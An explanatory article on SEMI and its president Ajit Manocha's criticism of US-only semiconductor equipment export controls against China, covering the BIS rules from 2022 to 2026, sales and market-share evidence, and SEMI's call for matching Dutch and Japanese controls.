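# Ajit Manocha and SEMI on US semiconductor export controls, 2023–2025

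## Who Manocha and SEMI are, and what the export rules say

Ajit Manocha is an Indian-American engineer who heads SEMI, the global trade association for companies that supply computer chip designers and manufacturers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, arguing that China could use the chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons. SEMI's members supply many of those machines. Manocha and SEMI have criticised parts of the rules, mainly those that other producing countries have not adopted. Most of that criticism appears under SEMI's name rather than his.

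### Manocha and SEMI

Before joining SEMI, Manocha worked on the customers' side of the industry, for chipmakers. According to SEMI's biography, he was a research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where he obtained more than a dozen patents on chip manufacturing processes. He later became chief manufacturing officer of Philips Semiconductors (now NXP), ran worldwide operations at Spansion, a flash memory maker, and led GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other companies' designs. While there, he also chaired the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a separate US group. He also oversaw joint ventures, including a chip factory that Philips set up with TSMC of Taiwan and a packaging business in Suzhou, China.

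SEMI (2017) announced on 21 February 2017 that Manocha would succeed Denny McGuirk as president and chief executive on 1 March. He still held the post in October 2026, when Liu (2026) interviewed him at the trade show SEMICON West for *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035*.

SEMI's members include the US toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research, their competitors in Europe, Japan and South Korea, and firms from Taiwan and China. Its board also draws from several countries. Mary Puma, head of the US toolmaker Axcelis Technologies, became chair in January 2023 (SEMI, 2023). Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI Announces Election of Tien Wu, ASE CEO, as International Board Chair* reports the later election of Wu, head of the Taiwanese chip-packaging company ASE, as chair and Benjamin Loh of the Swiss supplier Comet AG as vice chair.

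Members also set the association's policy. Webinar slides from the ESD Alliance (2026), SEMI's group for chip-design software companies, describe a trade and export control committee that meets monthly to coordinate positions. SEMI's Washington staff then present those positions to officials and Congress as the shared view of the industry. Agreement on export controls is hard to reach because the association can include companies with conflicting interests. If only the United States requires a licence, Applied Materials may lose a Chinese order to Tokyo Electron of Japan. If Japan adopts the same rule, Tokyo Electron loses the order too, and the Chinese customer loses another supplier. These conflicts probably explain why SEMI's 2026 priorities call for "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls" without naming any country that should adopt them.

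SIA has fewer such conflicts. It is an American group that mainly represents companies that design and make chips, the customers of SEMI's toolmakers. Its members are therefore the first affected by a restriction on selling AI processors to China, while a restriction on selling etching machines first affects SEMI's. SIA's statements are not evidence of SEMI's position, although the two groups often object to the same rule in similar language and Manocha's earlier role at SIA makes them easier to confuse.

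### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations on jurisdiction, US rules apply to everything inside the United States, to US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and to some goods made abroad. Whether a particular shipment needs a licence is a separate question, and many items under US jurisdiction do not need one.

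An export can need a licence because of the item and its destination, or because of the recipient. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code and a set of technical limits, and a machine that fits the entry needs a licence for export to the countries concerned. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled items only under licence. BIS later wrote the Affiliates Rule to extend these listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

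End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. A basic etching tool needs no licence for a Chinese plant if the exporter knows that the plant makes only older chips, but it does need one if the plant also makes "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, "advanced-node" means a production process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors. Exporters have to find out which kind of plant they are selling to, and several told BIS that two companies could check the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions. They asked for a published list of restricted plants. BIS replied in its October 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that it too preferred to name plants on the Entity List where it could, but that the list would never be complete and exporters would still have to do their own checking.

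Another end-use control applies to parts and materials for building chipmaking equipment in China. BIS reasons that a Chinese toolmaking industry would make the other controls obsolete.

The regulations also bar US citizens and companies from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence, even when the goods involved are entirely foreign. Support includes shipping equipment, servicing it, and "facilitating" a shipment. BIS told companies that a manager who takes part in the decision to ship may be facilitating the shipment, but clerical staff who process invoices or run computer systems are not. The October 2023 rule loosened this control for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

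Exporters can apply for a licence to supply advanced-chip production in China, but BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The 2023 rule makes two exceptions, with a presumption of approval if the plant in China belongs to an American or allied company, or if a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction does the same job as the American one. The second exception matters for SEMI's case because it amounts to an official admission that refusing a US sale achieves little when the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. How much it helps an exporter depends on how readily BIS accepts the evidence of equivalence.

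Two other provisions extend US controls to foreign-made goods. Under the de minimis threshold, a foreign product falls under US jurisdiction if controlled US content exceeds 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment itself derives from US technology. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the best-known case, in which in 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei because TSMC's factories relied heavily on American machines.

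### A foreign lithography machine under the 25% and 0% thresholds

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The October 2023 rule defined one class of them partly by overlay, a measure of how accurately the machine lines up one printed layer with another. The class covers overlays above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres. Machines with a lower overlay have a separate entry.

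Suppose a foreign manufacturer sells a machine for $50 million, and it contains $10 million of American parts. Under BIS's guidance, the manufacturer counts only the parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the same destination. If those are worth $4 million, controlled US content is 4/50, or 8% of the machine's value. That is below the usual 25% threshold, so the machine is outside US jurisdiction, at least under this rule, and the manufacturer needs no permission from Washington to send it to China.

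Under the October 2023 rule, the threshold for this class of machine is 0% when the buyer will use it to develop or make advanced logic chips. The same $4 million, or a single controlled part worth a few hundred dollars, now puts the machine under US jurisdiction. If the buyer makes only older chips, the 25% threshold still applies and the machine stays outside US jurisdiction.

The 0% threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has the item on its own export control list. When the rule came out, BIS named only Japan, which had listed such equipment on 23 July 2023. BIS's current text adds the Netherlands, with a date of 9 September 2024. So from 17 November 2023, when the rule took effect, until the following September, a machine of this class bound from the Netherlands for an advanced Chinese logic plant came under US rules if it contained any controlled American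 part, while an identical machine from Japan was exempt from the 0% threshold.

BIS explained that it did not need to add its own controls where another country maintained an equivalent one. However, the legal text requires only that the other country list the machine, and a government that lists a machine can still license its sale. The clause was still in force in August 2026, under a different equipment code.

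### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives the government's two stated aims as slowing China's development of AI that could change warfare and impairing its development of its own chip industry. BIS has also cited nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and mass surveillance. It gives little weight to a Chinese buyer's civilian status because of what it calls Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of removing barriers between commercial research and the armed forces. The industrial aim is wider than the military one because it also covers Chinese toolmakers with no army customers.

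The first rules, released on 7 October 2022, restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment essential to making them. They also added the control on US persons who support Chinese production and created two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. The restrictions applied to China and, from January 2023, to Macau.

On 17 October 2023 BIS released two more rules. One adjusted the technical limits for AI chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make evasion harder. The other, the equipment rule, added types of etching, deposition, cleaning and lithography-related tools. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced equipment, which had applied to China and Macau, to all countries under a US arms embargo. BIS made two concessions to industry in the equipment rule. It narrowed an earlier control on parts for Chinese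 toolmaking, which it accepted was too broad, and it gave American and allied toolmakers until the end of 2025 to replace certain Chinese suppliers or obtain licences. SEMI issued a statement on the new rules that month.

In September 2024, the United States and several allies introduced shared controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for such agreements. Its 42 member countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The ESD Alliance's slides list quantum technology, advanced chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing and the newest transistor designs among the items the new controls cover. Members of Congress have since proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allies to do more.

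The largest package for toolmakers followed on 2 December 2024. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. It put 140 more organisations on the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. The targets included chip factories, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the equipment controls.

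Two new foreign direct product rules in the package went further than the earlier ones. A foreign-made tool could now fall under US jurisdiction because it contained a chip made with American equipment. CSIS pointed out that this could in theory cover every chipmaking tool in the world, since even Chinese production lines used American machines. BIS narrowed the effect by restricting the targets. One rule covers the most advanced tools when they are going to China or another embargoed country. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only for advanced-chip plants and for organisations marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. Few organisations had that mark at first, with nine new entries and seven modified ones according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

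In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS justified the extension by China's response to the earlier controls, saying that Beijing was funding chip research, extra factories and domestic toolmakers. Another reason for the extension was that it closed a route used by US toolmakers. According to CSIS, they had greatly expanded production outside the United States over the previous five years so that they could keep shipping to China within the letter of the law.

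The rules also treated SEMI's foreign members differently depending on their country. CSIS counted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, on a list of those excluded from certain equipment licence requirements. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. A Korean toolmaker shipping from its home factory therefore faced US rules that a Japanese one could avoid. The standard for exemption was also stricter than in 2023, since a country had to both list the equipment and apply the same licence review policy as the United States.

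Two later rules concern chips more than machines. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and told BIS not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled to be published and take effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high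 risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions.

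## How US-only controls are said to send customers to foreign suppliers

SEMI argues that US-only export controls cost American toolmakers money without stopping the Chinese factories they target. The argument has five steps, each with a premise that may not always hold.

1. A US-only rule makes American tools illegal, slow or risky to buy. For the damage to go beyond the sales that the rule forbids, customers must also come to distrust American suppliers of tools that need no licence.
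2. A foreign company offers a comparable tool. This is the premise of foreign availability: the tool has to do the same job, and the supplier's government has to allow the sale.
3. The customer switches, and some foreign makers remove American parts so that US rules no longer reach their products. The replacement has to work well enough on the production line, and the maker has to find substitutes for the parts.
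4. The American company loses revenue that would have paid for research. This follows only if buyers elsewhere do not make up for the lost orders.
5. The restricted factory gets its equipment anyway. Here foreign availability has to hold for every tool the factory cannot do without.

The final step is much harder to establish than the loss of an order. Lam Research can lose a sale to one good Japanese etching machine. But a chip factory contains about 1,200 multi-million-dollar tools, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) by William Reinsch and two colleagues at CSIS, and production can stop if nobody will supply a single essential type.

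### The argument in SEMI's documents

SEMI had already set out most of these steps in a statement in August 2020, a week after Washington widened its restrictions on Huawei. According to SEMI (2020), the narrower rules of that May had cost American suppliers $17 million in sales to "firms unrelated to Huawei" by mid-July. The association expected the wider rules to make American supply look unreliable and lead foreign customers to call for the "design-out of U.S. technology". It added that lower global revenue would mean less research, which would harm national security.

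The sum is tiny compared with the billions of dollars that American toolmakers earn in China each year, and SEMI did not explain in the statement how it calculated the figure. But the figure covers only about two months, and the customers were not the ones Washington had targeted. If it is right, it supports the premise that distrust also affects sales that the controls allow.

Manocha made the argument himself in a letter on 25 January 2021 to Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's nominee for commerce secretary. In a passage that SEMI published in its *Notice of Inquiry*, he wrote that US-only controls on items with comparable foreign versions are "generally ineffective in supporting national security goals" and likely to erode any American technological advantage. Reuters, working from a copy of the letter, reported that he also told Raimondo that foreign competitors were increasingly marketing goods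 as "free from U.S. export controls" (Freifeld, 2021, *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China*). The trade publication eeNews Europe reported his further argument that, as customers design out American products, the US government loses sight of what the technology in use can do and where it is heading.

In an appendix to the letter, SEMI charted the major types of chipmaking equipment and materials and found competitive foreign alternatives to nearly all the American ones. This is good support for the claim about lost orders, although SEMI is an interested party. It is weaker support for the claim that controls fail, because the few exceptions may be exactly the tools a government would choose to restrict.

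SEMI described much larger losses in its 31 January 2023 filing to BIS on the October 2022 rules. It said American companies' share of the Chinese equipment market had been shrinking for two years as Chinese customers anticipated new curbs, and that the decline had sped up since October. Freifeld (2023), in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China*, wrote that, according to the filing, some firms had reportedly seen a 20% decline in market share in recent months. SEMI expected US-only controls to divert billions of dollars in sales to competitors.

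These figures are hard to check. The report names no companies, and a 20% decline from half the market could mean a fall to 40% or to 30%. John Cooney, SEMI's vice president for global advocacy, described the association's role in such filings as "the conveyance of observations and opinions" in *SEMI Focus on Public Policy*. The figures are therefore best read as what member companies told SEMI rather than as a measurement of the market.

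When BIS tightened the rules again on 17 October 2023, SEMI was far more guarded. In a two-sentence statement, SEMI (2023) accepted that a robust US chip sector was central to the administration's national security objectives, then said that "given the risks of unilateral and broad controls" it would continue to evaluate the consequences and tell the administration about the effects on supply chains. The statement did not mention lost customers or foreign competitors, ask for any change to the rules, or quote Manocha. SIA (2023), in its own statement the same day, warned that such controls "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere".

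The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the deadline for comments on the October rules to 17 January 2024. SIA (2024) filed 16 pages of comments on the equipment rule that day, and the US-China Business Council also commented, but searches found no filing by SEMI.

### Rising sales and falling shares

American toolmakers' sales to China grew while the controls tightened. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) said that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold more than $20 billion worth of tools there in 2024. He said that ASML, the Dutch lithography company, sold over $11.5 billion worth and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion.

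House investigators found that the five companies' combined sales to China reached $38 billion that year, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for 42% of Lam's sales, 41% of KLA's and 36% of Applied Materials', close to the figures for ASML (36%) and Tokyo Electron (44%), according to TrendForce's (2025) report on the findings. If the controls had driven many Chinese buyers away from American suppliers, the gap between the American companies and the other two would probably be wider.

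Gregory Allen of CSIS traced the trend further back in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The three American companies' combined revenue from China grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate.

There have been signs of a decline since then. Lam's revenue from China fell 10% year on year in the last three months of 2024, to $1.4 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported that China's share of the company's revenue had dropped from 40% to 31%. All three American companies still earned more than 30% of their fiscal 2025 sales there, according to *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*.

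The same article reports that China's direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest level since 2017. This customs figure alone would greatly exaggerate the loss, because American companies now ship much of their equipment from factories in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Allen found that the three companies' estimated equipment sales to China rose from 1.1 times US exports of such equipment in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024.

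Higher sales do not disprove SEMI's claim, which concerns market share. Suppose Chinese factories spend $20 billion on tools in one year and $40 billion two years later, while American companies' share falls from 50% to 40%. American sales rise from $10 billion to $16 billion, but they would have reached $20 billion at the old share. Toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that something like this was happening, and that their growth in China was well below what it would have been without design-out. The CSIS team acknowledged that there is too little public data to estimate the losses to foreign rivals, partly because companies fear investors' reaction. It recommended that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers on the share of Chinese tenders they win. Without such data, the claim depends heavily on the word of companies with an interest in looser rules.

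Stockpiling makes the sales figures even harder to interpret, because Chinese chipmakers expected further restrictions and bought equipment early. The average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, while the price of ASML's comparable machines rose only about 20% worldwide. Rhodium attributes the difference to Chinese buyers moving to more advanced models while they still could. By mid-2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch deposition company ASM were telling investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall, because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

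Fear of future controls can therefore raise American sales for a time while giving the same customers a reason to look for other suppliers, so the boom years are weak evidence against SEMI's argument. A later fall in sales, such as Lam's, does little to support the argument either, since orders would drop after stockpiling even if no customer had switched.

### Sales lost to allied competitors

Some of the evidence that does not come from toolmakers is in an April 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by Reinsch and colleagues. The economists found that non-US suppliers of Chinese chip companies had higher revenue and profits after Washington put those customers on its export control lists, while affected American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%. They also found that American firms were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls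 did not directly target. This fits SEMI's first step, although here the American seller withdrew, perhaps for fear of breaking complicated rules, and the buyer need not have lost trust in the seller.

McGuire cites House investigators' finding that, between 2022 and 2024, the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. He concludes that allied firms filled gaps left by American firms and took market share from them.

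That conclusion is probably right for some tools, but the combined figure overstates the effect. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make the lithography machines that ASML still sells to China, as McGuire notes elsewhere in his testimony, so ASML's sales of those machines did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so its share of the increase would be a better measure. Some of the increase may also reflect stockpiling, since restricted factories had the strongest reason to stockpile.

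Manocha's remark about rivals' marketing has some independent support. One industry participant told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its products as outside US jurisdiction. The participant believed the practice was widespread. Allen, who is more favourable to the controls, heard from industry sources that Chinese customers were requiring both American and foreign suppliers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States.

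How far customers can switch to foreign suppliers depends on the machine. According to McGuire, the most advanced tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on components that only American firms make. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 can also apply to a tool with no American parts, but they exempt Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of the two largest foreign competitors.

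### Sales lost to Chinese competitors

Allied controls would not stop US toolmakers from losing orders to Chinese competitors. If Japan and the Netherlands adopted every US restriction, Tokyo Electron could no longer replace Lam as a supplier to a restricted factory, but Naura and AMEC, the leading Chinese toolmakers, still could, and they would face less competition.

Beijing was supporting these companies long before the controls. Allen points to a 2006 plan for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and a 2015 roadmap with targets for Chinese-made equipment, including 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nanometre production by 2025. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad US rules. Allen also notes that China came to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and the machines that make them without being prompted by US export controls.

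The controls did change what Chinese customers wanted, though. For years chipmakers had resisted government pressure to buy local tools because foreign ones were better. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS argue in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) that the risk of losing foreign supply led these customers to follow the government's plans. In an early case that supports their argument, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology, which occupied more than 800 staff at the company and its suppliers. According to Allen, no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. It was reacting to what had happened to the telecommunications company ZTE the year before.

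Estimates of how much of their home market Chinese toolmakers hold differ widely.

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| 2023 | 40% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% on another estimate | Allen |
| 2023 | 14% | McGuire |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

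The figures for 2023 alone range from under 10% to 40%, so the table does not show a single trend. Allen's lower figure measures the dollar value of equipment, while Reinsch and colleagues define theirs as the share of tools produced domestically. But the two sources that give figures for successive years both show a rapid rise. Shivakumar and colleagues put the Chinese share at 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main businesses of Lam and Applied Materials, and think the gains probably come from equipment for older chips. US rules still allow most sales of that equipment.

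Chinese industry bodies have also urged customers to avoid American products. On 3 December 2024, a day after the largest US package, four associations issued coordinated statements, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024). The China Semiconductor Industry Association said that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that Chinese industries would have to be cautious about buying them. It also invited companies from other countries to become reliable suppliers, which is close to what SEMI had predicted in 2020. However, its warning was about chips, so it is more relevant to SIA's members than to SEMI's. The translators add that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so the statements are better evidence of what Beijing wanted customers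 to do than of what customers had decided.

None of these sources divides the lost American sales between allied and Chinese competitors. Chinese competitors would have made some of their gains without any controls, and the estimates cannot separate those gains from the ones the controls caused.

### Research money and the restricted factories

Reinsch links sales to research in *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, writing that if the private sector "is not making money, it is not investing in research and development". But a company that loses an order in China may gain one elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company based its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers and that it did not matter which country made them. Allen accordingly argues that the controls moved demand for advanced tools to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States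 without destroying it. His argument answers SEMI on advanced equipment, but it does not apply when an American company loses orders for older equipment to Naura, because the Chinese factory still gets built and makes the same chips with Naura's machines.

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on export control policy at the White House and State Department. He wants stricter rules, but he confirms much of SEMI's account of restricted factories still getting equipment. He told Congress that the most advanced plant of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had lost all access to American technology but continued to receive tools and maintenance from companies in allied countries. This helped such plants expand and produce a higher proportion of usable chips.

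Even so, he thinks the controls have slowed China considerably. In November 2025 it could not make logic chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. It was three generations behind the leading manufacturers, up from two in 2019. Its best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one.

However, much of that delay is not evidence for US-only controls. McGuire attributes it partly to China's lack of advanced American etching and deposition tools, but above all to its lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, at Washington's request. The clearest success in his testimony therefore came from a restriction that an ally enforced on its own company.

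CSIS analysts who emphasise design-out accept that the controls have delayed China, and disagree with McGuire mainly about how long the delay will last and what it costs. Shivakumar and colleagues agree that the controls have kept China from going beyond 7 nanometres in the near term, but consider the main effect to be faster adoption of Chinese equipment. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions and sustained investment in US innovation.

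McGuire draws the opposite policy conclusion from the gap SEMI complains about. He would impose China-wide restrictions on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced production uses. That would also cut off many sales of equipment for older chips, including sales that American companies can still make legally.

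## The request for matching controls in the Netherlands and Japan

A US-only export rule can let Tokyo Electron take an order that Lam Research has to refuse. The US government could put the two companies on equal terms by letting Lam sell, or the Japanese government could do so by blocking Tokyo Electron's sale. SEMI has asked for both, and in January 2023 it gave priority to tighter rules in allied countries.

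### The 2021 letter and the 2023 filing

Manocha wrote to Gina Raimondo in January 2021 that export controls "create a level playing field" and do the least harm to American security and competitiveness when "all major producing nations" control the same item. According to Freifeld, he also suggested in the letter that the United States work with countries such as the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea on common objectives for restricting China's access to chip technology.

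SEMI wanted allied governments to agree on restrictions with Washington, and in the same letter it asked Raimondo to correct the August 2020 rule on Huawei. That rule had expanded US authority over foreign companies' sales and had unintentionally covered some foreign-made production and test equipment.

By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to move closer to the US rules of October 2022, but the details were still secret. In its filing of 31 January, SEMI welcomed the agreement but warned that it might not go far enough. SEMI feared that the allies would copy only the US restrictions on specific tools, which Freifeld quotes it as calling "largely ineffective" on their own. It wanted the allies to also match the broader US controls on advanced factories, and to stop their engineers and others from supporting those factories.

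Without matching controls in the Netherlands and Japan, SEMI wrote, China could go on making advanced chips. Its factories would keep the machines they already owned, and they could buy Chinese tools and anything else that was unrestricted, and rely on engineers from other countries for expertise and maintenance.

SEMI asked Washington to consider foreign availability and license more equipment for Chinese customers without military ties if the allies' controls turned out weaker than US controls. This request was unlikely to succeed, because BIS gives little weight to a Chinese buyer's civilian status.

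Lam would benefit if it could compete for the order, or at least if its Japanese rival, Tokyo Electron, lost it too. Tokyo Electron would do worse in either case than under a US-only rule. Whatever its merits as security policy, SEMI's request would in effect help its American members at the expense of some foreign ones.

### How servicing keeps a restricted factory running

Chipmaking machines need constant servicing after delivery. In *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, Faisal (2026) writes that servicing the lithography machines ASML has already installed in China includes repairs, software updates and training.

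Suppose a Chinese factory bought ten Dutch lithography machines before the Netherlands restricted them. With the supplier's engineers on call, each machine runs 90% of the time, so the factory gets the output of nine machines running nonstop. A ban on new sales prevents it from buying an eleventh machine but doesn't reduce the output of the first ten, which a software update may even increase.

Now suppose the Dutch government also bans servicing and spare parts. The factory's own technicians take longer to make repairs, and they strip two machines for parts to keep the other eight working. If those eight run 75% of the time, the factory gets the output of six machines running full-time, a third less than before. These figures are invented. The real loss would depend on how many spare parts the factory had stockpiled and how much its technicians had learned from the supplier.

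The same factory also needs etching and deposition tools. If it can no longer get American ones, it can order Japanese replacements, as long as Japan has not listed those models and lets its engineers install them. A restriction on the factory itself would stop these orders even for models no government had listed. SEMI therefore asked for controls on advanced factories as well as on engineers.

SEMI's phrase "largely ineffective" is too strong for controls on machines that never reached China. The Dutch block on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines left Chinese factories with none to repair, and McGuire credits the block with more of China's delay than any other restriction. A list of controlled tools is much less effective against equipment that a factory already owns or can replace with an unlisted model.

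### What the Netherlands and Japan did

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them on 1 September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch added two older ASML models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

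These lists, and the controls that several allies introduced together in September 2024, brought the allies closer to the common objectives that Manocha had asked for in 2021, but left a gap in services and staff. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in War on the Rocks that Japan and the Netherlands never matched some parts of the US controls, including the restrictions on citizens working in advanced Chinese factories. According to McGuire, SMIC's most advanced plant lost American support but kept receiving allied tools and maintenance, which is close to what SEMI had predicted in 2023.

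In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools. This could have closed part of the gap, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The conditions for exemption concerned a country's equipment list and licence reviews, so a country could apparently meet them without restricting what its engineers did in China.

The exemption had mixed effects for SEMI's members. It spared Dutch and Japanese toolmakers a second set of licence applications and left licensing decisions to their own governments, as is normal in a multilateral system. But it left American toolmakers still competing with them wherever Dutch or Japanese rules were looser than US rules.

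### "Country neutral"

SEMI's John Cooney defended the January 2023 filing in a post on the association's website. He described SEMI as "pro-supply chain, pro-industry and country neutral" and free trade as one of its basic principles. He wrote that the filing was not "a deviation or reversal" from that principle. He explained that governments in the seven regions where SEMI works often ask what companies think, and that other industry associations had answered the same request from BIS.

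The post is partly consistent with the filing. Cooney said that SEMI opposed unilateral actions that ignore the global nature of chip manufacturing, and an association can oppose those while accepting controls that several governments adopt together. The claim of neutrality is harder to defend, because asking other governments to restrict their engineers' work in advanced Chinese factories goes well beyond passing on opinions, and the cost would fall on particular countries' companies.

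SEMI Europe, the association's European arm, later gave the European Union nearly opposite advice. According to Evertiq's *SEMI Europe advises against export controls*, the group published a paper warning EU politicians to think carefully before copying US restrictions on chip exports. It accepted that the EU should worry about rivals acquiring its technology, but argued that free trade was still the best route to security and that export controls should be "a last resort for cases with genuine concerns for national security". It also feared that heavy restrictions would undermine the European Chips Act, which aims to double the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by the end of the decade.

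A Dutch official who read both documents would have received conflicting advice. SEMI had told Washington that the allies' restrictions might be too weak, while SEMI Europe was telling Brussels to be reluctant to restrict anything. The two positions overlap in principle, because advanced chips with military uses could count as a genuine security concern. SEMI Europe also wanted the EU to "speak with a common voice" on export controls, which would make coordination with Washington easier.

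Most likely, each office was representing the companies closest to it. American toolmakers had already lost access to the restricted factories, so allied controls would cost them little and hurt their competitors, while European suppliers still had sales to lose. If so, "SEMI supports multilateral controls" is a position both groups can accept, but it is little evidence of how strict they want the controls to be.

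### Manocha's interviews

Manocha used the formula himself in 2023 at a trade show in Penang, Malaysia. In Tech Wire Asia's *Semiconductor*, he gave SEMI's motto as "pro-global supply chain, pro-industry, pro multilateral policies". He also called governments' race to build their own chip industries "a blessing", because factories in more countries would make the world less dependent on a few hubs.

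In an interview that The Washington Times (2023) published on 5 October, twelve days before the new US rules, Manocha described SEMI, which has Chinese and American members, as neutral in the "chip wars" and said it required members to comply with international trade rules. But he no longer wanted governments to stay out of the industry. He said they needed to "work together to solve national security problems and not disrupt supply chains". He approved of recent trips to Beijing by Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. So his idea of governments working together included talking to China as well as agreeing on restrictions against it.

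Manocha cited SEMI's role in a dispute between two American allies as an example of successful diplomacy. Japan had tightened controls on exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and Manocha said SEMI acted as a back channel. He advised South Korea not to retaliate and advised Japan on how to limit the damage. "The result was we got the export control process down to 30 days," he said. The newspaper dates the dispute to 2018, but Japan announced the restrictions in July 2019. The newspaper also reports that South Korean chip output did not suffer, but Manocha is its only source for how much SEMI contributed.

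In that case Manocha worked to make an existing control faster and more predictable, which would suit nearly all of SEMI's members. He did not ask other countries to adopt Japan's restrictions. The 2023 filing required SEMI to take sides among its members. His interview with the newspaper contains no comparable request for controls on allied engineers.

Manocha also said that Chinese companies without high-precision tools faced "an uphill battle" to catch up with suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, because the machines depend on trade secrets and sophisticated engineering. The remark supports the case for allied controls, since the Dutch and Japanese governments regulate those companies' exports, but it also suggests that restrictions on machines alone can be more effective than SEMI's filing implied.

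Manocha reportedly discussed members' views in an interview with Bloomberg's *Daybreak Asia*. Utmel's *Global Semiconductor Industry Outlook*, an undated summary on an electronics vendor's blog, paraphrases him throughout, so his exact words are uncertain. According to the summary, he said that companies hit by export controls were generally unhappy, while those that saw the measures as multilateral were generally content. He also said that companies would not complain about restrictions that ensured national security, but that many could not always see how the restrictions did so.

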